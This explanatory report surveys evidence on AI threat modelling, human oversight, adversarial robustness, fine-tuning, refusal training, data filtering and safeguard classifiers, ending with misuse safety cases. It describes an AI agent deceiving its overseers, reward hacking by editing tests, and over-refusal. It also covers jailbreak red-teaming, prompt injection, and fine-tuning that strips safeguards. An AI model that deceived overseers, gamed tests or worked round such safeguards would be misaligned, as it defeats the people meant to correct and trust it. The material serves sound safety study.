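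Scandariato and colleagues describe other experiments in which the choice of method made little difference to the number of threats people found. In one, 33 students used either misuse cases or an extended version that also maps the system's structure. Both groups found about the same number of threats, but those using the extended version proposed significantly more ways to reduce them. In another, seven professionals used two libraries of ready-made misuse cases, and the choice of library made no difference to the number or type of threats they found. But with only seven people, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

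### How much STRIDE users overlook

Scandariato and colleagues studied STRIDE, Microsoft's checklist of six kinds of security threat, over three years of a university course. In teams, 57 master's students in computer science analysed a system that a newspaper publisher might use to produce and sell digital editions. In the first two years the system had no security controls. In the third, the students first added controls on who could log in and what each user could do.

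Researchers with security expertise marked the reports. They counted the correct threats, the incorrect ones and those that a team had overlooked, which gives two measures:

- share of findings that were right = correct / (correct + incorrect)
- share of threats found = correct / (correct + overlooked)

| | First two years | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 41 students in 10 teams | 16 students in 4 teams |
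| Average time per team, in person-hours | 25 | 74 |
| Correct threats per hour | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Share of findings that were right | 81% | 76% |
| Share of threats found | 36% | 31% |

The rate of 1.8 threats an hour excludes the time spent writing them up, and including that time lowers it to 0.9. The third-year results are weaker evidence because there were only four teams and only one expert marked their work.

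A manager who receives a STRIDE report like these can trust most of what is in it but cannot assume it is complete. Teams also varied widely around the averages. One team found 53 threats and overlooked two, while another found eight and overlooked 52. Eight of the ten teams in the first two years found 22 or fewer.

The number of correct threats a team found was unrelated to the hours it reported spending on the analysis. Teams that rated the search for threats as more difficult tended to find more of them. Scandariato and colleagues suggest that these teams may have understood the task better. The students generally did not seem to realise how much they had missed.

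Scandariato and colleagues saw no particular threat that teams repeatedly missed in the two categories with the most omissions, information disclosure and denial of service. This suggests that the pharmacy could find more threats by having two teams work separately and then merge their lists. If each team found 36% of the threats and their omissions were independent, together they would find 1 − 0.64², or about 59%. Real teams would probably miss some of the same threats, so the gain would be smaller.

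The researchers measured omissions against STRIDE's own catalogue, so even a perfect score would leave out hazards that are not security threats.

The STRIDE analysis seemed to improve the students' security requirements. Before using it, the third-year teams neglected how the system would verify users' identities, although their instructors had explicitly asked about this. Afterwards they proposed strong passwords, login sessions that expired and monitoring for suspicious attempts. The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from spending more time with the system.

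### Whether student results apply to professionals

The students lacked experience, but they had more training in the method than many practitioners. They attended three lectures of two and a half hours each and a four-hour practical session. According to a Microsoft report cited by Scandariato and colleagues, most practitioners had two hours or less of training in threat modelling. The students also had a grade at stake and a realistic system to analyse.

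*An experimental evaluation of bow-tie analysis for security* directly compared graduate students with security experts on another method, a diagram that places an unwanted event between its causes and its consequences. The students performed about as well as the experts, but the case was well defined and the setting was familiar. Experience may matter more for an AI product with new kinds of user, which is neither well defined nor familiar.

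A study of industrial experts suggests that the order of the work affects which threats people find. Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) compared two techniques similar to STRIDE, one that considers risk at the start and one that considers it at the end. The experts who considered risk first found twice as many high-priority threats and discussed in more detail whether each attack was feasible. Those who considered it last found more medium and low-priority threats and finished early. The two techniques did not differ in productivity, so counting threats per hour would not have shown the most useful result. This was a case study, and differences between the groups of experts may explain some of the results.

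If the pharmacy considered risk first, it would agree early that a dangerous combination of medicines matters more than a fraudulent £50 refund. The team could then spend most of its time on dangerous combinations.

### Farsight and people who build AI applications

Many people who build applications on language models have no training in security or safety. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) tested Farsight, a tool that helps such people think of harms while they write the instructions for a model. It shows news reports about related incidents and uses a language model to suggest uses, the people affected and possible harms. Users can edit the suggestions and add their own. Farsight Lite has fewer of these features.

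In an earlier design study with ten people at Google, three of the four with expertise in responsible AI said they usually thought about harms at this stage, compared with none of the six without it.

The main experiment had 42 participants, also at Google. Each first spent up to ten minutes listing, without help, the harms that an email summariser might cause. They then had up to 25 minutes to do the same for a program that detects abusive text, this time with the help of Farsight, Farsight Lite or a written guide that combined two existing resources. Finally, they spent up to ten minutes on an article summariser, again without help. The researchers compared each person's first and last lists.

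| Tool used in between | Participants | Average change in the number of harms listed without help |
|---|---|---|
| Farsight | 14 | +2.42 |
| Farsight Lite | 14 | +3.00 |
| Written guide | 14 | −0.14 |

The final task is the most informative because the participants no longer had Farsight. While they used it, their lists could include harms the language model had written and they had only selected.

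At first, most participants began by considering how the technology might fail, such as by producing an inaccurate summary. After using any of the three tools, more of them began with who might use the application and for what. Farsight also led people to consider those affected indirectly. For the abusive-text detector, it sometimes suggested that an employer might use the program to screen job applicants, which usually surprised participants. A developer who considers only the intended purpose misses this kind of foreseeable misuse.

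Seven raters judged how likely and how severe the harms were, without knowing which tool had produced them. Average ratings did not change significantly, so people seemed to list more harms of similar quality. But the raters barely agreed, scoring 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Ratings this inconsistent could easily hide a change in quality. Four of the raters were among the paper's authors.

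Wang and colleagues tested whether each group had changed but did not compare the size of the changes between groups. They also suggest that the written guide may have tired some people, three of whom listed fewer harms afterwards. Participants did the final task in the same session, so the experiment did not test whether the habit would last a month. The researchers also had no complete list of harms, so nobody can calculate what share the participants missed, whereas Scandariato and colleagues could do this for STRIDE.

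### Threat modelling with language models

Some recent studies use language models for part of the analysis, but most test something narrower than finding new threats. For example, *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) gave five models the names of six known threats and had them choose the matching STRIDE categories. The pharmacy has the harder problem of thinking of the threats itself, and six examples are too few to establish a reliable error rate even for sorting.

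*Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) found that small changes in wording, spacing or line breaks could alter how well models classified threats and whether they gave a valid answer. A team using a model to classify threats should repeat the analysis with different wording and look into any differences in the results. The study had no human participants, so it does not show whether people would notice the model's mistakes.

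*Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) proposes a better test of that question. Participants would receive a system diagram, advice from a language model, both or neither, and the researchers would measure how well they judge whether proposed threats are real. The researchers piloted the test with 41 students before a planned study of practitioners.

By contrast, *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) collected practitioners' opinions of three methods for analysing systems that include generative AI. The practitioners gave one method the highest scores on every measure, including how well it revealed threats specific to generative AI and how much effort it required. The threats they found most valuable to identify included prompt injection, in which text that the system reads contains hostile instructions, and tampering with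 training data. These ratings could help predict which method a team will keep using. They are poor evidence of how many threats the team will find with it, since Scandariato's students found STRIDE fairly easy but missed most of the threats.

Measuring what a threat analysis misses requires a list of known weaknesses to compare it with. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* gets this list by analysing two programs whose makers deliberately built in weaknesses. It compares a tool assisted by a language model with Microsoft's tool, giving both only the design and its description. This avoids relying on experts who may have missed threats themselves, but the list covers only the weaknesses that the makers chose to include.

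### People who supervise an AI system

Once a system is running, an overseer has to find faults in its work, usually in much less time than an analyst has at the design stage. *Are You Sure?* (2026) tested whether 303 people would recognise that an AI agent was deceiving them. Only 2.7% did, and experts in the relevant field were more susceptible than others.

The researchers attribute the failures to mistaken ideas about how such agents work rather than to carelessness. If they are right, telling users to pay more attention would not help much. The pharmacist might need to learn, for example, that the assistant can quote a leaflet accurately and still leave out its most important warning.

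The failure rate in this study may not apply to every human overseer. The researchers concealed the study's purpose so that participants would behave naturally, and a trained reviewer who knows that some cases contain errors might do considerably better. But many real users are more like the participants than like that reviewer. The finding on experts also gives reason not to assume that a pharmacist will oversee the assistant well just because she knows a lot about medicines.

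Overseers can do harm as well as fail to prevent it, because they sometimes overturn correct answers. Let e be the AI system's error rate, c the share of its errors that the overseer corrects, and w the share of its correct answers that she wrongly changes. The error rate of the two together is:

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

Suppose the pharmacy's assistant is wrong in 5% of cases, and the pharmacist corrects 60% of those errors but wrongly changes 4% of the correct answers. The errors she misses make up 2% of cases and the errors she introduces make up 3.8%, so the combined error rate is 5.8% and her review makes the service slightly worse. If she wrongly changed only 1% of the correct answers, the combined rate would fall to just under 3%.

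The same pharmacist could increase the error rate if the assistant improved. If the assistant were wrong in only 1% of cases, and she still corrected 60% of its errors and wrongly changed 1% of its correct answers, the combined error rate would be about 1.4%, because she would introduce more errors than she removed. The pharmacy would therefore have to repeat the comparison whenever its supplier changed the model. It would also have to weight the two kinds of mistake by how much harm they do, as it does when it sets a threshold.

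A fair test compares the person alone, the AI system alone and the two together. If the pharmacy compared only the pharmacist with and without the assistant, it might find that the assistant helped her but miss that the assistant did better alone. To measure automation bias, the test must also include cases in which the assistant is made to give a wrong suggestion. The pharmacy can then compare how often the pharmacist is right when the assistant's suggestion is right, when it is wrong and when there is none. If she does worse with a wrong suggestion than with none, the suggestion is misleading her.

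Some faults are nearly invisible to someone reviewing one case at a time. Suppose a CV-ranking tool puts 20% of well-qualified younger applicants in the bottom half, and 35% of equally qualified older ones. Each low ranking might be reasonable on its own, so a recruiter could check every file carefully and never notice the pattern. A monthly table of rankings by age would make it obvious.

### Adding a checker or dividing the work

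The simplest form of oversight is to have a person review whatever the AI system produces. Developers often choose this without measuring which cases the person handles better than the system. They could instead find out where human attention makes the most difference and build the workflow around that.

MASAI, a randomised trial of AI-supported breast screening in Sweden, used the second approach. Under a planned division of labour, the AI system gave each mammogram (a breast X-ray) a risk score, which determined how many radiologists read it.

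In a simplified example, having two radiologists read each of 1,000 mammograms takes 2,000 readings. Having two read only the 100 that the system scores highest, and one read each of the other 900, takes 1,100 readings, or 45% fewer. The main risk is that the system scores a cancer too low, because that mammogram then loses the second reader who might have caught it.

For this reason, the number of cancers found at screening would not be a sufficient measure of success. It does not directly show how many cancers everyone missed, and it can rise because screening finds slow-growing tumours that would never have caused harm. MASAI's primary measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result but before the next screening is due. Some of these are new, fast-growing tumours that nobody could have seen earlier, but others are cancers that screening missed, and those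 misses matter most. Random allocation helps to separate the two, because new tumours should be about equally common in both groups.

The pharmacy could divide its work in a similar way. The assistant could answer questions about storing medicines, a pharmacist could answer every question about combining them, and two pharmacists could review the few questions that involve pregnancy. The equivalent of an interval cancer would be harm discovered after the assistant had told a customer that everything was fine. If the pharmacy counted only the problems that pharmacists caught, it would favor a system that handed over many easy cases and missed the difficult ones.

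### Can oversight make a bad system look acceptable?

The scholar Ben Green argues that requirements for human oversight can legitimise flawed systems. For example, an employer might hesitate to buy the CV tool if it knew that the software ranked some qualified applicants unfairly. The purchase may seem responsible if the law requires a recruiter to review the results, or the seller promises that one will. But if the recruiter has forty seconds for each application and rarely disagrees with the ranking, the review does little beyond persuading the employer to buy the tool.

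Oversight can also shift blame onto the overseer. When an applicant complains, the tool's seller can point out that a person made the final decision, and the employer can blame the recruiter for missing the error. Neither has to explain why the tool was suitable for hiring. An *Are You Sure?* participant who failed to recognise deception would be in much the same position as the recruiter if a company had named that participant as its safeguard.

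People should still have some power over such systems, because someone has to be able to stop a malfunctioning system, hear an appeal or deal with a case that its designers never imagined. A wrongly rejected applicant would be worse off if nobody at the employer could change the result. The alternative to an AI system may be an unaided recruiter with her own biases, so an imperfect combination of person and AI can still be an improvement.

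A sensible response is to require evidence that oversight works before relying on it, as with any other control. The employer would first have to justify using the tool for hiring, then show that recruiters correct enough of its errors in realistic conditions. This answers much of Green's concern, but only if the employer will abandon the tool when the evidence is poor. The EU AI Act's oversight duty would not by itself guarantee that, since a provider can let people override a system without showing that they do so when they should.

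### Conditions for useful oversight

An overseer needs enough time to do the check. If a proper review takes the pharmacist 12 minutes, she can complete 40 in an eight-hour shift. If the system sends her 60, she cannot review them all properly. But extra time does not guarantee good reviews, as Scandariato's teams showed, so the pharmacy should limit the number of cases and test what she finds in the time available.

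The Farsight experiment suggests that people think of more harms when they can see concrete uses and the people affected. Similarly, an overseer needs to see the customer's question, the relevant leaflet and the assistant's answer together, along with an explanation of the mistakes the assistant tends to make. To spot unfair patterns, she also needs results for whole groups. Asking her to form her own view before she sees the assistant's answer could reduce that answer's influence on her, though it would take longer.

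**Authority to override.** The experiments on finding threats did not test this condition, but even perfect detection is of no use if the reviewer cannot act on it. The pharmacist must be able to stop an answer before the customer acts on it, without first getting a manager's permission. If her employer rewards her for clearing the queue and questions every override, she may seldom use this authority.

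Confidence and professional expertise are poor substitutes for measuring performance, because the students did not know what they had missed and the experts were easier to deceive. The pharmacy can add realistic test cases with known errors to the pharmacist's queue, make sure that none reaches a customer, and record both the errors she catches and the correct answers she changes. It will need more than a handful of cases. By the rule of three, if she catches all of 30 inserted errors, her true miss rate could still be about 10%.

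## Experiments on training methods and safeguards

Because people miss many of an AI system's mistakes, developers also try to improve the model or add automatic safeguards around it. Most experiments on these methods compare two versions of a system that differ in training or safeguards. The drawbacks of a method can be harder to find than its benefit, which is usually in the paper's abstract.

### Adversarial training and its cost

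An attacker can make an image classifier mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) addressed this with the robust objective, which trains a model on the most damaging changes its developers can find.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests such models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. In the main test, an attacker can change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. On the leaderboard in late 2020, an ordinary model labelled 94.78% of unaltered pictures correctly but none of the attacked ones. The model from Mądry's group correctly labelled 87.14% of unaltered pictures and 44.04% of attacked ones. The two networks differed slightly in size, which may explain a little of the gap.

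Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on the use. If all errors are equally bad, the robust model makes fewer of them only when attackers alter enough of the pictures:

break-even share = loss on unaltered pictures / (loss on unaltered pictures + gain on attacked pictures) = 7.64 / (7.64 + 44.04) ≈ 15%

A farm's fruit-sorting camera should therefore keep the ordinary model. A website that screens uploads for banned images faces people who want to fool it, and each successful attack may do far more harm than mislabelling a holiday photo. The site's operators might therefore accept the loss even if attacks were much rarer.

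Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, prove that a trade-off between robustness and accuracy exists in a simple setting. They argue that robust models learn to rely on different features of a picture than standard models do. An unexpected benefit is that these features seem to match human perception better.

Models have improved since then, but robustness still comes with a loss of accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from the leaderboard with ordinary ones. For each test, the table gives the scores of the most robust model and the average loss for all the robust models compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar design.

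| Test | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy under attack | Average loss on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 75.13% | 44.78% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet (a larger photo collection, with smaller changes allowed) | 78.80% | 62.12% | 8.5 points |

The CIFAR averages are rough because Bunzel often had to use a related design's score when nobody had published an ordinary score for the exact design. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 loss falls to 14.0 points.

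The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model scores 99.5%, which is 5.9 points above the most robust one. If the ordinary model got every attacked picture wrong, the break-even share would be about 7%, half what it was for the early model.

The leading CIFAR-10 entry in Bunzel's audit uses *MeanSparse* (2024), which blocks small variations in the internal signals of an adversarially trained model. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) instead gives first place to a model by Bartoldson that has the same network design. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so neither paper can show which robust model is best today.

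RobustBench applies the same attacks to every model because developers can easily overestimate their own defences. On the 2020 leaderboard, four published defences had less than 2% accuracy under those attacks. Bunzel warns that the leaderboard's scores may not hold for damaged pictures or new conditions.

### Models with equal test scores

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found that models with equal scores on an ordinary test may behave differently when conditions change. This problem is called underspecification because the training data and the test don't contain enough information to determine which model will work better elsewhere.

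Suppose a hospital trains the same X-ray model twice, starting from different random numbers. Both versions are right on 94% of test images from the hospital's scanners. When the hospital buys a new scanner, one version drops to 93% and the other to 81%. Nobody could have predicted this from the original test, even with more images from the old scanners.

The hospital needs to test both versions separately under each operating condition in its use case, such as each type of scanner, and should choose between them based on those results. It should repeat the tests after retraining, even if the headline score hasn't changed.

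### Fine-tuning can weaken safeguards

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. For instance, the pharmacy might fine-tune its rented model on 5,000 past conversations so that the assistant learns the pharmacy's style.

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi et al., 2023) appeared as companies were starting to customise models such as Llama and GPT-3.5 Turbo. It found that harmless, commonly used training data could weaken a model's safety training, although less than malicious data did. The pharmacy could therefore make its model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even if its training data contained no dangerous conversations.

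A later experiment suggests that the damage from fine-tuning depends on the kind of safeguard. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several models on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats. Some models used circuit-breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous material, and this protection quickly stopped working. For others, the researchers had removed the dangerous material from the original training data, and fine-tuning did not increase these models' knowledge of it. Harmless fine-tuning can apparently restore knowledge that a safeguard only suppressed.

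Researchers have also found that fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced this effect but found it brittle. A few good examples seemed to undo the damage almost immediately, but the good and bad examples had responses of different lengths. After the researchers matched the lengths, they could again make the models repeatedly worse and better. A developer therefore can't judge the effect of fine-tuning just by checking the examples for harmful content.

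After fine-tuning, the pharmacy should run the same tests on the old and new models, including:

- dangerous requests that the old model refused, and harmless requests that resemble them;
- each excluded use, such as choosing a dose for a particular person;
- subjects that don't appear in the fine-tuning data;
- the filters and handovers around the model, because its answers may now look different to them.

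An experiment on a training method or safeguard should compare failures as well as successes. If the old model refused 980 of 1,000 dangerous requests and the new one refuses 940, the refusal rate has fallen by only four percentage points, but the number of dangerous requests that get through has tripled, from 20 to 60.

### Safe-completions

Refusal training teaches a model to either answer or decline each request. This works poorly for dual-use requests, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) give an example in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. OpenAI's o3 model received two requests for the same technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks. It answered one in full and refused the other, which sounded slightly more suspicious.

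Their alternative, safe-completion, judges the answer instead of guessing the user's intent. The model first learns to choose between a full answer, general information without dangerous details, and a polite refusal that offers safer alternatives. Further training then scores each answer from 0 to 1 for helpfulness, h, and safety, s:

reward = h × s

A dangerous answer with a safety score of 0 gets no reward, however helpful it is. A bare refusal might be perfectly safe but score only 0.1 for helpfulness, so the model does better by giving a safe overview that scores 0.6.

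The formula doesn't impose a strict safety limit, though. An answer that slightly breaks the rules might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety. Its reward would be 0.72, which is higher than the reward for the safe overview. OpenAI's scoring system must therefore penalise small violations heavily enough that they don't lead to a higher reward.

Yuan and colleagues compared two experimental models meant to differ only in safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which used safe-completion but differed from o3 in many other ways. Outside reviewers judged answers to 2,000 requests related to illicit behaviour, without knowing which model had written them.

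| | Experimental models: refusal training | Experimental models: safe-completion | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety score from reviewers, out of 1 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Share of comparisons in which it was more helpful | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The experimental pair gives the better evidence about the training method. Its safety scores were close, so the clearer gain was in helpfulness.

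A larger automated evaluation used about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT. Of the two experimental models, the safe-completion model was safer on dual-use requests but slightly less safe on openly malicious ones. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably less severe. On 620 requests related to biological risks, the two models were equally safe, and the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale.

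That scale favours the new method because it gives a bare refusal the lowest mark and a refusal with useful alternatives a higher one. Some of the improvement on malicious requests therefore follows from the definition of helpfulness. OpenAI also wrote the safety policy and designed the automated graders. The outside reviewers are a useful check because they used their own judgement of safety. But the requests came from ordinary ChatGPT traffic, so the study provides little evidence about determined attackers.

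Researchers are still trying ways to make refusals more useful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps a firm boundary between requests a model should answer and those it should refuse, but has the model explain its refusals and suggest alternatives. This approach could suit a company that wants clear rules about what its assistant will not do.

### Removing dangerous material from training data

Some developers publish a model's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can download and change the model. Users can then remove any filter around the model and may be able to train away its refusals. According to O'Brien and colleagues, a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, could consistently undo earlier safeguards designed to withstand such training.

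Researchers tried to prevent models from learning dangerous biology. They searched the training documents for a list of suspicious terms, and a small classifier could then check the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. The full process used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. In the main stage of training, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, 8.42% of the total.

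The filtered models, each with 6.9 billion weights, resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the kind of material the filter had removed, more than ten times as much training as the best existing safeguards could withstand. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. However, each attack took only about 17 hours on two specialised chips, so a well-funded attacker could try for much longer.

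The researchers used harmless questions about related biology as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, but on the original multiple-choice test, picking the longest answer was right 46% of the time. To avoid mistaking good guessing for knowledge, they removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also ran a version that did not show the choices together.

Filtered models could still answer correctly when the researchers put the missing information in the prompt, as a search tool might do. Circuit-breaking helped prevent this, and the two methods together generally worked better than either alone. However, no combination withstood an attack that used both further training and information in the prompt. The researchers also tried teaching the models false information about biological threats and found no convincing benefit.

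The models were much weaker than today's leading ones. A stronger model might work out some missing facts from ordinary textbooks, so developers can't assume the same filter would work as well at a larger scale.

### Anthropic's safeguard classifiers

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can also check conversations as they happen. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system from Anthropic in which one classifier checks the user's request and another checks the model's answer as it is generated. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written set of rules about harmful and acceptable content. The system refused 0.38% of real traffic and added 23% to computing costs.

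*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a new system that reads each answer together with the request, because an answer can look harmless out of context. A check of the model's internal signals, which uses very little compute, covers all traffic, and only the roughly 5.5% that looks suspicious goes to a separate classifier.

The researchers paid outside testers to look for attacks that would get detailed answers to eight dangerous questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five of the questions.

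| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Added computing cost, relative to the earlier design | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, rebuilt for comparison | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 100% | 0.073% |
| Request and answer read together | 2 in 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues reduced refusals by about a third, from 0.073% with the rebuilt version of the earlier design to 0.05%. They emphasise a larger fall, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The reduction in computation is much more impressive than the one-third fall in refusals.

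The evidence that protection improved is weaker than it looks in the table. If the first and last systems were equally vulnerable and every attempt was independent, the last system would still do better by chance, by at least the observed margin, about 15% of the time. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the researchers changed the questions and payments between some tests.

In about 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found an attack on the final system that worked on all eight questions. The two-stage version had also passed this test, but experts working outside the payment scheme later broke it with considerable effort and automated tools.

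The final system combines the check of internal signals with the separate classifier partly because their errors overlap less than those of two separate classifiers. This fits Yang's finding that a weaker second control can add more protection than a stronger one if it catches what the first misses. But the check depends on the model whose signals it reads, so the developer would need to test it again, and perhaps retrain it, after fine-tuning the model.

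Dual-use requests may account for a large share of the refusals. A refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals per million requests. If biologists sent 2% of the requests and received all the refusals, 2.5% of their requests would be refused. Such uneven refusals are a concern because the check of internal signals flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Anthropic could help customers estimate how refusals would affect them by publishing refusal rates for different kinds of work.

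### Which safeguard suits dual-use questions?

The three methods suit different products because they act at different stages. OpenAI's method changes how a model answers, filtering limits what it learns, and Anthropic's classifiers can stop an answer partway through.

| Method | Good fit | Poor fit |
|---|---|---|
| Safe-completions | Questions with a useful general answer but dangerous details | Subjects in which even a general answer would help an attacker |
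| Filtering training data | Downloadable models, and specialised knowledge that few users need | Knowledge central to the product, or systems that can look up what is missing |
| Safeguard classifiers | Severe misuse of a model that the company runs itself | Downloadable models, or subjects in which honest and harmful requests look alike |

For example, a customer might ask the pharmacy's assistant which common medicines are dangerous to take together. Most people who ask this want to avoid an accident, though some could be planning to poison a relative. Removing this knowledge would make the assistant much less useful, and blocking the question would leave honest customers less safe. A safe-completion could name the dangerous combinations and explain what to do if someone has taken one, without describing how to cause the most harm.

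Filtering the training data may make more sense for a company releasing a general model for anyone to download, because few of its users need detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses and users can switch off classifiers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company keeping a filtered model on its own servers could give trusted users, such as vaccine researchers, access to a separate database of the missing information.

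### When cheating in training spreads

Changing a training objective can also affect behaviour that the developer wasn't trying to change. Reward hacking means earning a high training score without doing the task as intended, for example by editing a program's tests instead of fixing the program. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an experiment in which a model that learned to reward hack during training also began to behave badly in other ways. A flaw in one training task could therefore affect customers who use the model for something else.

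The most direct solution is to correct the scoring so that cheating doesn't earn a higher score. Developers can also remove any examples of the bad behaviour they find in the training data, but this may discard useful material too. For example, the pharmacy might have thousands of excellent answers from a pharmacist who was rude to customers, and want the assistant to learn her knowledge without her rudeness.

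*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a way to keep an assistant from learning unwanted behaviour from its training data. If a pharmacy's training examples included rude replies, the pharmacy would add an instruction to be rude during training, then remove it before customers use the assistant. The instruction already accounts for the rudeness, so training does less to make the assistant rude in general. The method worked better when the instruction was better at producing the bad behaviour before training.

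With this method, the assistant may lose some of the pharmacist's knowledge as well as her rudeness if lessons learned under the special instruction carry over only weakly to ordinary use. A second paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that the bad behaviour could still occasionally appear without the instruction. Suppressing one habit could also affect another for no clear reason. In one experiment, discouraging a model from replying in Spanish changed how well it learned to write in capital letters.

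Follow-up work found further problems. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), the special instructions often failed to produce the behaviour they asked for, possibly because the original models refused. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) cites evidence that using the same instruction throughout training can make both good and bad behaviour depend on features of the prompt. The pharmacy's assistant might be polite in every test but rude when a customer's message resembles the training instruction. To catch this, the pharmacy would have to test the assistant with many different prompts, including some that resemble the instruction, and check both its manners and its advice.

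## Tests before release and the claims they can support

An experiment can show that one training method tends to produce fewer dangerous answers than another. A company about to release a product needs a claim about the version of its system that customers will use, and it has to explain why its tests support that claim. An assurance case sets out this explanation so that others can check it.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

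*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) quotes a UK defence standard under which a safety case should be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid". In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan ask for a defensible argument that the system is "acceptably safe", which allows for some remaining risk.

The pharmacy might claim that in fewer than 1 in 10,000 answers about combining medicines, its assistant wrongly tells an adult customer that two medicines are safe together. It would argue that software checks every pair of medicines against a table of known interactions, and that the assistant hands over to the pharmacist if either medicine is missing from the table. As evidence, it could offer a pharmacist's check of the table and a test in which the assistant answered 30,000 independent, realistic questions without making this error, the number that the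 rule of three requires.

A critic can object to each part separately. The pharmacist may have checked last year's table, which weakens the evidence. The argument has a gap if the software can mistake a misspelt medicine for a different one. The claim covers only adults, so it doesn't help a mother who asks about her young son. These problems would be much harder to spot in a folder of test results without an argument connecting them.

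For narrow systems, engineers can follow AMLAS, a method from the University of York for building an assurance case for a machine-learning component. It starts from the safety requirements of the wider system and then covers the component's data, training, verification and deployment. A team building a pedestrian detector can do this because it knows which vehicle and roads the detector is for.

The simplest argument that a general-purpose model is safe from misuse is that it lacks the ability to help someone cause serious harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls this an inability safety case. Once tests suggest that a model has a dangerous ability, its developer has to argue instead that the safeguards are good enough, which is harder because someone may find a way past them.

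### Turning red-team effort into a risk estimate

The UK's AI Security Institute has asked which measurements of a safeguard should inform a release decision, and what thresholds developers should set for them. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) propose one answer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. They imagine a company whose chat assistant could help people cause large-scale harm. The company wants to show that, with safeguards, the assistant adds less than a set amount of expected harm each year.

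The example concerns novices, who have little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and who spend more than two weeks on an attempt. The company's safeguards include refusal training, filters on requests and answers, identity checks, account bans and daily fixes for newly found weaknesses. It measures the effort needed to defeat them in four steps:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the help a novice would need.
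2. Paid testers try to get them answered. The company records the time each tester spends and grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the same model without safeguards.
3. The company adds time for account bans. Another team measures how hard it is to get a new account, so the main testers can keep working while the company adds that delay to their totals.
4. The company combines the results into a curve showing how long it takes to get any number of requests answered.

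Suppose a novice can make Q useful requests a day to an unprotected assistant. Getting r answers then takes r/Q days. Safeguards add E(r) days, the time spent getting past them. Clymer and colleagues assume that the same answers are equally useful however long they took to obtain:

chance of success with safeguards after r/Q + E(r) days = chance without safeguards after r/Q days

The company then estimates how long people would be willing to keep trying. If a is the number of attempts a year, D the damage from each success, p(t) the chance of success after t days and f(t) the distribution of the time people invest, the annual risk is:

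risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The company calculates this for a world without the assistant and for a world with the protected assistant. The difference is the marginal risk, which Clymer and colleagues call uplift.

In a hypothetical example, 100 people make an attempt each year. Ninety give up after 30 days and ten keep trying for 120 days. Without safeguards, each person gets a useful answer from the assistant every half day. Getting past the safeguards adds a day and a half per answer.

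| | Chance of success after 30 days | Chance of success after 120 days | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0% | 1% | 0.1 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 2% | 10% | 2.8 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0% | 2% | 0.2 |

With safeguards, a novice who persists for 120 days gets 60 answers. The unprotected assistant would give that many in 30 days, so the chance of success is the same 2%. Someone who stops after 30 days gets only 15 answers, which the unprotected assistant would give in seven and a half days. Clymer and colleagues assume that nobody succeeds in less than two weeks, so that person's chance is zero.

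If each success causes £10 million of damage, the unprotected assistant adds £27 million a year and the protected one adds £1 million. A company with a limit of £2 million could release the protected version.

### The assumptions behind the estimate

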